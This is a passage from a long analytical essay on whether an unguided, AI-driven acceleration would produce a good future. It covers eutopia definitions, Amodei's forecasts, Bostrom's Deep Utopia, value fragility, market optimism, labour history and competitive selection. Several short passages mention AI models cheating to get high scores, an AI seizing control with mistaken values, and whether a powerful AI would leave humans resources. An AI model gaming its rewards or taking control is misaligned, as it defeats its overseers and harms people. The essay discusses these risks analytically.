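| Abundance for everyone | Everybody has the health, wealth and freedom that only the luckiest have now | A rich world in which a billion people can't afford the new medicine |
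| Near-best future | The world achieves at least 90% of the value that was attainable | A happy world on one planet, if a much larger one would have been far better |
| Perfect society | Nobody has a justified complaint | Every society so far |

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It calls a future near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has at least 90% of that value, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. The paper defines these percentages through gambles. For example, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than the certainty of a future worth 40% of the best feasible one.

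Many disputes arise because people judge the future by different standards. An optimist may predict that AI will cure cancer and end poverty, while a pessimist replies that humanity will probably lose most of what it could have had. Both could be right, because the optimist compares the future with today and the pessimist compares it with the best attainable future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the authors concedes that the percentages can mislead. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best future, a figure that makes it sound barren.

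Even the lowest standard is open to dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Someone who leaves animals out will find the improvement obvious.

### Abundance and its conditions

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes abundance for everyone in detail. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what it could achieve in 5 to 10 years.

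His forecast for medicine starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year drives more than half the progress in biology. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and scientists could have made many of them sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He infers that enough intelligence could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He allows that the speed-up could be larger, but is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. The results he thinks might follow include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, cancer deaths down by 95% or more, cures for most mental illness,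 and a lifespan of about 150 years.

He is less confident that everyone would benefit. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, twice what several East Asian economies managed in the late twentieth century. He thinks this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take slightly more than a decade, and longer if the population kept growing.

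Amodei says this outcome depends on people avoiding AI's dangers. It also depends on governments and companies bringing the benefits to poor countries, which he says won't happen by default. Democracies would have to stay ahead in AI. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Society would also need a new way of sharing income. He expects people to keep useful work for a while, since AI that does 90% of a job makes the remaining 10% more valuable, but he thinks AI will eventually be too cheap and capable for this to continue. He suggests a universal basic income as a small part of the answer and admits that nobody has worked out the rest.

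The essay therefore gives only weak support to the view that utopia will come by default. Amodei thinks market forces will deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits, but that fairness and freedom will take a struggle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote a sequel in January 2026 to detail the risks. According to Axios, he thinks governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate these risks, though he remains optimistic that people will get through.

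*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes producing wealth from sharing it. Over the last century, technological progress raised average incomes by about 1% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. A century of progress in a decade might raise them by the same factor, and abundant AI and robot labour could raise them much further. But a few owners could take most of the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that the size of the gains will encourage countries to cooperate. A tenth of an economy 100 times as large as today's is worth 20 times as much as half of today's economy, so a country could accept a smaller share and still be far richer. This won't persuade leaders who care more about outranking their rivals than about how much they have.

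### What abundance might leave out

Suppose every condition holds and AI can do everything better than people can. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this a "post-instrumental" state, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can also redesign human nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison, since they still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better.

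Bostrom distinguishes losing one's job from a deeper redundancy. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks people could cope with the end of paid work by developing a culture of leisure, with more room for the arts, sport, games and conversation. Deep redundancy would also make some leisure activities unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep a person fit while she slept, so she would not need to exercise, and an AI could edit a language into her brain, so she would not need to study it.

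Bostrom is still optimistic. Life could be full of intense pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". But someone who trains for years to climb a mountain may feel differently about it if a machine chose the mountain to keep her busy. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in a deep utopia could no longer do. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends a way of weighing pleasure against meaning, so the book can't show whether the compensations would make up for a loss of meaning.

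Amodei worries less about meaning. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind, and that he enjoys biking up a mountain although others are faster. This answers the complaint that AI would be better at everything, but it is a weaker answer for people who want to be needed, such as a nurse who values her work because her patients depend on her. Personal relationships may help them. According to Arena's *A Solved World*, Bostrom considers a "gift of purpose", in which a friend asks for something that only you can give. For example, a bride may want her sister to write a wedding speech even if a machine could write a better one.

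If being needed matters a great deal, a society that solved every problem would take away something valuable. No society could then offer everything at once, which is one reason to doubt that a perfect one is possible.

Another reason is that people want different lives. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick listed dozens of people, including Socrates, Moses, Picasso, Gandhi and Hugh Hefner, and asked whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He then asked readers to imagine creating any world they liked, whose inhabitants could leave and create their own. If you made yourself emperor, your subjects would leave. A world would be stable only if none of its members could find a better one that would accept them.

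People can't create their own worlds, so Nozick proposed a framework in which they could found, join and leave communities. A community could be communist or strictly religious, provided its members stayed by choice. Utopia would be the framework itself, which would contain many ways of life. The framework suits a world of abundance, where people could afford to move and to try ways of living that might fail.

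The framework still requires some control, because someone has to stop communities from conquering each other or locking their members in. Children are also a difficulty, since they don't choose where they grow up. Digital minds would be a greater difficulty, because a community could design its members never to want to leave. The framework also doesn't settle how communities should divide the resources outside them.

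### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that almost every future would be worthless unless human values shaped it in detail. His argument has four steps:

1. Human values have many dimensions, including novelty, real achievement and conscious experience.
2. Losing just one of certain dimensions can ruin everything else.
3. Other minds would not automatically arrive at these values.
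4. Valuable things come about because someone who values them works to create them.

His examples mostly support the second step. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not about actually discovering anything or helping a friend, would live in a permanent illusion. (Nozick's book describes a famous example, a machine that gives people any experience they like.) A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

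For the third step, he argues that boredom is a quirk of human evolution. A machine pursuing almost any goal would explore only until further searching stopped helping, and would then repeat the best method it had found. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it would exist only if somebody valued it. He therefore concludes that the future will go badly if nobody steers it.

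Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts the second step. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the designers leave out a whole value, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Modern AI learns from examples, and a system trained on many pictures of faces usually produces something very like a face. Grace expects a learned version of human values to contain errors too, but much less destructive ones.

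A commenter on Grace's essay replied that an AI trying to maximise a score would look for the mistakes in its model of morality. Similarly, a system that recognises ordinary faces may give its highest score to a pattern that nobody would call a face. Christiano's report that today's models already cheat to get high scores gives the reply some support. But the reply applies mainly to an AI that pushes one goal to the extreme, and less to one that acts within the range of examples people have checked.

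Grace also questions whether the errors would be permanent. They might be if one AI suddenly takes over, but if AI systems gain influence gradually, it depends on whether people can correct the systems faster than their influence grows. Laws and social pressure already partly restrain many agents whose aims differ from the public's, such as companies and political parties. Even if corrections stopped too early, Grace thinks the result might be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post argued in *What is human morals and metamorals?* that only a singleton with an overwhelming advantage could optimise a single goal relentlessly, and that a world of competitors would be harder to make uniform.

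Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that seizes control and has badly mistaken values, and weaker against an unguided acceleration in which people still have influence. Even if nobody directs the acceleration, many people who value friendship and discovery still pursue them. Gradual disempowerment would make the two cases more alike, because people who hold human values would have less and less effect on what happens.

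### One mistake in a splendid world

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion without assuming a hostile or alien AI. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives, on Earth or beyond. People are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could miss most of its attainable value because of a moral error its inhabitants never notice.

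Their first evidence is historical. Since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is happening now, although they differ on what it is. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

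Digital minds could be the next such case. They could become conscious and vastly outnumber people while the law treats them as software that their owners may use as they wish. Even if they did not suffer, their lives could be much worse than they needed to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that companies would have a commercial reason to train these minds to deny having feelings, whether or not they had any. Giving every copy a vote would also be dangerous, because whichever minds copied themselves fastest would soon control the government.

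People could make an even larger mistake in how they use space, and no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output, so the first settlers might claim nearly everything within reach. If the law let them keep it, a few people could own most of the universe. Dividing it equally among everyone alive would give some to people who would waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would rather leave it untouched, which would be a terrible waste if planets full of flourishing people are better than bare rock.

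The value of the future can be modelled as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If there are ten independent factors and each reaches 80% of its best possible level, the future has about 11% of the attainable value (0.8¹⁰).

| Number of factors | Value if each is at 80% | Level each needs for a mostly great future | Level each needs for a near-best future |
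|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 93% | 99% |
| 20 | 1% | 97% | 99.5% |

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their numbers fit a model with five factors. A future that is better than three-quarters of the alternatives then scores 0.034, while the best feasible one scores about 0.48, so a future can rank in the top quarter and still have only 7% of the best feasible value.

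### Objections to the multiplication

If the factors add up instead, ten factors at 80% give a future worth 80% of the best. Which rule is right depends on the factors. Multiplication makes sense when one good is worth little without another, as a trillion lives would be worth nothing if none were conscious. Addition makes more sense for separate places, since misery on one planet doesn't reduce the happiness on another.

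A near-best future could still be hard to reach even if value adds up across places. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are far better than most other good uses. As one piece of evidence, they cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about what minds unlike ours could experience.

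The result of the multiplication also depends on how people count the factors. If someone rates freedom as a single factor at 80%, then splits it into ten parts, each part has to be at about 98% to describe the same world. Rating every part at 80% would describe a much less free world. The 11% figure therefore illustrates how losses can compound, but is not an estimate.

The odds also depend on whether getting one moral question right makes a society more likely to get the others right. Suppose a society has an 80% chance of getting each of ten moral questions right. If those chances are independent, it has only an 11% chance of getting them all right. If the same good judgment decides every answer, the chance could be as high as 80%. A society that treats digital minds well might also divide up space more wisely, so the real figure is probably in between.

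*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. Including such futures would make an undirected process look more dangerous, but it wouldn't make the best futures rarer.

### Whether a very good future is already close to the best

Many people think value has a ceiling: once billions of people are flourishing, adding a billion galaxies of flourishing people matters much less. If they are right, the common-sense utopia could have 80% of all attainable value.

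Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that it depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, then humanity adds only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so value still grows roughly in proportion to resources.

The ceiling might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it limits each separately, and one happy solar system is enough to reach half of the upper limit. A civilisation spread over 20 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each would fill about 2 × 10^21 solar systems. If just one part in 2 × 10^21 of it were bad, that would be a whole solar system of misery, enough to bring the total below half of the attainable value. Subtracting bad from good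 before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of happiness were exactly balanced by a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system would make the future count as mostly great.

Their reply to the view with separate limits shows that a vast civilisation would almost certainly contain too much misery, but it doesn't rule out a small and careful civilisation that does very well. On this view the common-sense utopia remains a great success, and the sensible policy is to avoid expanding until people can prevent suffering. Such restraint is unlikely in an unguided race for space.

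Defining value through gambles gives people another reason to resist Moorhouse and MacAskill's view, which the two admit is not intuitively obvious. Under this definition, anyone who accepts that a common-sense utopia has less than half the attainable value must prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guarantee of that utopia. Someone may reasonably be surer that taking the coin toss is a mistake than that value grows with the number of galaxies.

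A single scale of value may also misdescribe what people want. A woman choosing between life as a nun and life as a jazz musician may find neither better. The two lives aren't exactly equal either, because a slightly larger convent garden wouldn't make her prefer the convent. If whole societies can't be ranked in the same way, "90% of the best" has no clear meaning. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't fit their scale. Even among views that do fit, they find that different ways of averaging can reverse which of two options looks better.

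A serious moral error remains a danger despite doubts about the scale. Enslaving a trillion conscious minds would be a terrible wrong even if nobody could say what percentage of value was lost.

### What an undirected process could reach

Many possible futures would be better than today. An unguided acceleration could lead to one of them, as the Industrial Revolution eventually did for most people, unless it caused extinction, permanent tyranny, or suffering that outweighed the gains. The fragility of human values matters for reaching one mainly if people lose all influence.

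Abundance for everyone is harder because somebody has to share the wealth, and the people who own the machines may not need anyone else's consent. This difficulty doesn't depend on the number of galaxies or on how factors combine. Amodei's own conditions are enough to show that technology alone won't bring abundance to everyone.

On ethical views that value scale, or that treat a future's value as the product of many factors, a near-best future looks unlikely without deliberate effort. On views that set a low ceiling on how good a future can be, a modest civilisation that keeps suffering rare may achieve a near-best future. A perfect society is probably impossible, so a well-run process would not produce one any more than a runaway acceleration would.

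The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* says MacAskill wants society to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state in which it can guide itself towards a near-best future. He prefers this to choosing one picture of the best future and aiming for that. As in Nozick's framework, people would agree on conditions before agreeing on which future to pursue. They would need enough control to postpone irreversible decisions, such as who owns the galaxies. Whether they then reached a near-best future would depend partly on whether their moral views converged.

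## Whether good outcomes would come without steering

Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen are more hopeful than MacAskill. They think an acceleration would tend to serve people even if nobody directed the whole of it. If they are right, premise 4 is false. But all three rely on steering more than their reputations suggest.

### What the optimists expect

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil starts from the idea that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his count, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. He expects nanotechnology to connect people's brains to computers in the cloud by about 2045, which would multiply their mental power millions of times. He admits that nobody can now comprehend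 such a change, but he thinks people will adapt because their minds will improve as it happens. If people become the superintelligence, they don't have to worry about a separate machine with its own goals.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, also makes an economic argument, that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market. He argues that companies have strong incentives to make AI beneficial because they build it to solve people's problems, and that it will reflect human values because it grows out of the human economy. Yet he also writes there that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve government and social institutions, and he wants AI's powers spread widely. He has long held both views. When the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up some dangerous technologies, Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*,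 replied that their development was inevitable but needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him describing a race to develop legal standards and defences in time.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, puts more trust in markets. He calls the market a "discovery machine" and thinks competition selects the most productive ideas, which then combine into better ones. He argues that when a product's price falls, everyone who buys it in effect gets a pay rise. If intelligence and energy became cheap enough, he thinks, all physical goods would eventually cost as little as pencils. He denies being a utopian and heads one passage "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". He calls the process the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and insists that the machine works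 for people. According to Crooked Timber's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), Land thought that capitalism and humanity were incompatible and sided with capitalism.

Even Andreessen's process needs some direction. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, wants liberal democracies to stay stronger than their autocratic rivals, and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He objects to central planning and to slowing technology down.

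In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects people to get used to each new wonder and go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He thinks whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that society will grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He expects people to find new things to do and want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. But he attaches large conditions. He says abundant intelligence and energy would make almost anything possible given "good governance", and he suggests solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available within limits that society sets. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is clearly that it won't, and Altman's own conditions support that complaint.

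Altman remained optimistic after the Hugging Face attack. In July, he reportedly said that the world was "in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By November, he was proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become.

So none of the three defends a completely unguided acceleration. Their arguments still matter to premise 4, because an acceleration might happen too fast for the governance they assume. People would then depend on whatever the acceleration does for them without that governance.

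### The record so far

Nobody was in charge of technological progress while child mortality and extreme poverty fell. Around 1800, perhaps four in ten children died before their fifth birthday. By 1990 the figure was about 9%, and by 2023 it was 3.7%, although that still meant 4.8 million deaths in a year. In 1990, about 2.3 billion people lived below the World Bank's current extreme poverty line of $3 a day. By 2025 about 800 million did, even though the world's population had grown by nearly three billion.

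But many people were in charge of parts of it. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He credited most of the rest to causes such as public health campaigns and medical advances. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization attributed about 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccines, which governments and charities largely pay for and distribute. China's escape from poverty fits Andreessen's account better, since it came after the government loosened central control after 1978, but the government chose to do that and could have chosen otherwise.

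The gains also took a long time to reach the workers who produced them. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the difference went to profits. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen argues that new machinery created more demand for capital than savings could at first meet, so owners of capital earned high returns. They reinvested much of their profit, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for the workforce. Gregory Clark's wage figures show earlier gains, so the length of the pause is open to dispute.

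Andreessen writes that 300 years of history prove that technology drives wages up. This is true of the whole period on Allen's figures, but a worker who started in 1780 would have died before the main gains arrived. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half between 1805 and the early 1830s as power looms spread.

A faster acceleration might shorten such a pause, because investment would speed up as well, but people would not speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up of technology with a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Weavers would have had to find new trades, and Parliament to pass factory laws, in those waking hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that the usual method of trial and error would be too slow for fast progress, not that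 fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

The record looks much worse for animals. Farmers now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens raised in crowded sheds. Competition made meat cheap for people but made these animals' lives worse. This happened because progress has mostly benefited those with some way to influence it, and animals can't buy, vote or go on strike.

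Institutions have needed most people for their labour. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, English landowners had to compete for the remaining workers. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but they rose anyway. AI could push wages down by adding workers faster than any population has ever grown. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions have served people partly because they needed them, then two centuries of progress are weak evidence about how people would fare in an economy that doesn't need them.

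### Order without a planner

An optimist can answer that markets serve people for a more general reason, which the economist Friedrich Hayek set out in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Prices lead people to respond sensibly to events they may know nothing about. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less tin, some switch to other metals, and the makers of those metals adjust in turn. Thousands of people respond, though hardly any of them know what happened. A planner who wanted the same result would need to know what every one of them could do without, and only the people on the spot have much of that knowledge.

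Hayek's argument explains why a good outcome doesn't always need a designer, and it counts directly against premise 4. Andreessen adds the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, with the rest going to everyone else. He also quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence.

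Even so, customers don't always get what they want. Altman gives the example of social media feeds, which identify people's short-term preferences very well and exploit them at the expense of what people want in the long run. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of automated customer service, which companies keep expanding to save on call centres although nearly everyone hates it. Both products passed Kurzweil's test of market acceptance. However, a competitor or regulator might correct these failures, and they matter less than a limitation built into the way markets work.

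A price reflects what people are willing and able to pay. Between two and three million people died in a famine in Bengal in 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had not been much shorter of rice than in earlier years. Wartime spending had pushed up prices, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace, so rice went to people who could afford it. Historians still argue about how bad the harvest was. But Sen's account is compatible with Hayek's, since a market can allocate rice efficiently to the highest bidders while labourers who can't afford it starve.

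AI could put many more people in the labourer's position. Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income, and AI then makes the economy ten times larger but cuts their share to 5%. Their total income would fall by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5 times the size of the original economy, while the owners' income would rise from 0.4 to 9.5 times. Companies would then respond mainly to the owners' demand.

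Andreessen argues from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage that a free market guarantees high employment whatever the technology. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But she needs him because her hours are limited. If a hospital can run another AI secretary for a dollar a day, it won't pay a person more than that for the same work. Ricardo's principle implies that the secretary could find some job, but not that it would pay for his food. If chips or electricity remained scarce, companies would save their AI for its most valuable uses, and human wages could stay high. The guarantee therefore depends on how fast AI can expand, and a runaway acceleration would change that.

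Horses faced the same problem. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

Unlike horses, people can own shares in AI companies, or vote for governments that tax the owners and pay everybody else. According to the Cato Institute, Kurzweil expects abundance to pay for a deeper safety net for workers who can't retrain. Andreessen accepts a welfare system but rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". That leaves him with little to offer people whose labour nobody will buy. Sharing has worked in Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil in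 1969, and it chose to set up the fund. Even Hayek, who argued for unplanned order, thought a rich society could assure everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

### Whether wiser agents would agree

Markets can only give people what they already want. Some people hope that wiser or richer agents, human or artificial, will come to want better things. If moral questions have right answers, better reasoners should find them more often, as they do in mathematics. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and today no government officially permits it. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out what was right better than people could, but he later abandoned this view.

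In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom argues that greater intelligence would not by itself make an agent behave well. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at working out how to achieve things, could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program can improve from beginner to world champion while its goal of winning stays the same. The thesis doesn't deny that moral truths exist, but to behave well an agent would have to care about what is right as well as discover it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand perfectly well that he is ruining his victim, and use that understanding to do it.

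Some philosophers, including followers of Immanuel Kant, hold that a fully rational agent would see a reason to respect others. If so, Bostrom's chess program isn't fully rational, however good it gets. This offers little protection in practice, because a machine could be extremely capable without being rational in Kant's sense. But the orthogonality thesis is limited too, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up human concerns more readily than a random goal.

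MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in "Convergence and Compromise" (2025) that society would aim at a near-best future through agreement alone only if most people arrived at the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. They doubt that this will happen, partly because present agreement may be shallow. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and a Christian who wants people to know God can both support a campaign against malaria, but once nobody is sick or poor, they would want different things from the rest of the universe. Careful thought might not bring them together, because they start from different convictions and would trust different ways of reflecting. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why all thoughtful people should reach the same moral view.

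Good outcomes might not require steering if people become very rich, because even a modest concern for others would then be enough for them to give away nearly all their wealth. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending on herself grows with the logarithm of the amount, and she also gains one unit of satisfaction for every $10 million she gives away. Once she has spent $10 million on herself, she gains more from giving away another dollar than from spending it. With a fortune of $1 billion she would give away 99% of it, and with $1 trillion, 99.999%.

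The result changes if she mainly wants to be richer than her neighbours, because then no amount is enough. Americans' charitable giving has stayed at about 2% of national income for decades, although the average income has more than doubled since 1970. But some very rich people do behave like the woman in the example. MacKenzie Scott has given away about $26 billion and still has about $27 billion.

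Altruism that takes few resources also matters for how a powerful AI might treat people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that wanted the Sun's energy could leave people their sunlight and still have almost all of it. Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people might be enough. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a request being small is not a reason to grant it. His example was the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. Earth's fraction of the Sun's output, applied to that fortune, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Both positions imply that an AI with no concern at all for people would leave them nothing. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely training is to produce a little concern.

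People with different goals can still bargain. Suppose one group wants nature left untouched near Earth, and another wants as many flourishing people as possible, anywhere. If the first group gets the nearby stars and the second the distant galaxies, both get almost everything they hoped for. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial agreement combined with such bargains offers a better chance of a near-best future than full convergence does. But a group with all the power has no reason to trade. Bargaining also gives people an incentive to make threats: a ruthless group could threaten to create a great deal of suffering unless others met its demands. Somebody would have to enforce agreements and punish threats, and a completely unguided process has no one to do that.

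### What competition selects for

The optimists expect competition to reward what people value, but Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that it rewards whatever spreads. What spreads and what people value have coincided for most of human history, he thought, only because of circumstances that may not last. Music, humour and play take time and energy, but they could also help a person attract a mate or win allies. In an economy of digital minds that can copy themselves or buy the skills they need, such activities might use time and energy without bringing any advantage. Bostrom imagined minds that work all the time and enjoy nothing, and minds that hand one task after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left, although the economy keeps growing.

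Scott Alexander generalised the argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He describes rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. As their numbers grow, food becomes scarce. Rats that give up art to look for food have more offspring, and after some generations there is no art, although every rat might have preferred the earlier life. The two companies in the race game faced the same kind of competition, but on the island the losers disappear, so understanding the problem doesn't help them.

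Alexander gives four reasons why human life isn't already like this. People have sometimes had more resources than they needed. Bodies have limits, so even slave owners had to let slaves sleep. Competitors often have to please people to win, as companies have to please customers. And people can coordinate, for example through governments. He thinks technology tends to weaken the first three, because a population of copies can use up any surplus, machines don't sleep, and companies could eventually have customers that aren't human. The remaining reason, coordination, is a form of steering.

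How quickly selection works depends on how fast everything is growing. Suppose one type of company or mind starts with a share x of the total and grows faster than the rest by s a year. The ratio of its size to theirs then grows exponentially, and it reaches half the total after

t = ln((1 − x)/x)/s

years. If x is 1% and s is one percentage point, this is ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. If all growth is 50 times faster, the advantage is 50 percentage points and the wait is about 9 years.

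| Starting share | Years to reach half, with an advantage of one percentage point | Years to reach half if all growth is 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 4 |
| 1% | 460 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,380 | 28 |

At the slower rate, selection this weak hardly matters, because laws, religions and technologies all change in 460 years, and an advantage in one century may be a handicap in the next. At the faster rate, a type goes from 1% to 99% in about 18 years. A rare type doesn't need much longer than a common one to become dominant, so a practice could take over even if almost everybody rejected it at first.

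Under the same formula, a tax or rule that removed the faster type's one-percentage-point growth advantage would stop its share from rising. The tax or rule would have to apply everywhere, however, or the faster type would grow in the places without it.

Selection is also weaker if people can postpone pursuing what they value. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Bostrom, pointed out in 2012 that settlers in space who care about happiness could spread just as fast as settlers who don't, by putting everything into expansion while there was territory to claim and then using their share to live well. They would sacrifice very little if their values survived the wait and nobody could take their territory afterwards. Protecting territory would again require some kind of order among the competitors.

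### Descendants who differ from us

The economist Robin Hanson largely accepts the prediction about competition but is less pessimistic about the result. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy run by emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Because owners can copy a good worker at will, wages fall to little more than the cost of running the hardware, and most emulations work for most of their waking hours. Hanson still thinks many of them would find their lives worth living, because they would be copies of unusually capable people who like their work, and because poor people throughout history have been glad to be alive.

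Hanson has since made a similar point about AI. Each generation differs from the last, and a farmer from a thousand years ago might find modern cities godless and lonely, but people who live in those cities don't usually think history went wrong for that reason. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is a fear of descendants with strange values, and that people are wrong to treat their own values as the standard for all time.

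What spreads is not always bad, even when it differs from what most people would choose. The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today because they have large families and most of their children stay Amish. If this growth continued, their way of life would eventually replace that of other Americans. Many of those Americans would regret it, but few would call it a catastrophe.

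Farm chickens are a less comforting example. Canadian researchers raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same food. At 56 days, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Breeders had selected for cheap meat, and many modern birds grow so heavy that they have trouble walking. People chose that goal, but a market that no one directs could also select for traits regardless of the animal's comfort. Hanson's emulations would start with human feelings because they would copy human brains, but other kinds of AI might have no feelings at all.

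Hanson's reply therefore undermines the assumption that descendants must resemble us for their lives to have value, but it doesn't show that selection would preserve the capacity to enjoy life. How much someone fears an unguided future will depend on whether they think that capacity helps a mind compete, and nobody has good evidence about whether it does.

### Choosing the direction of technology

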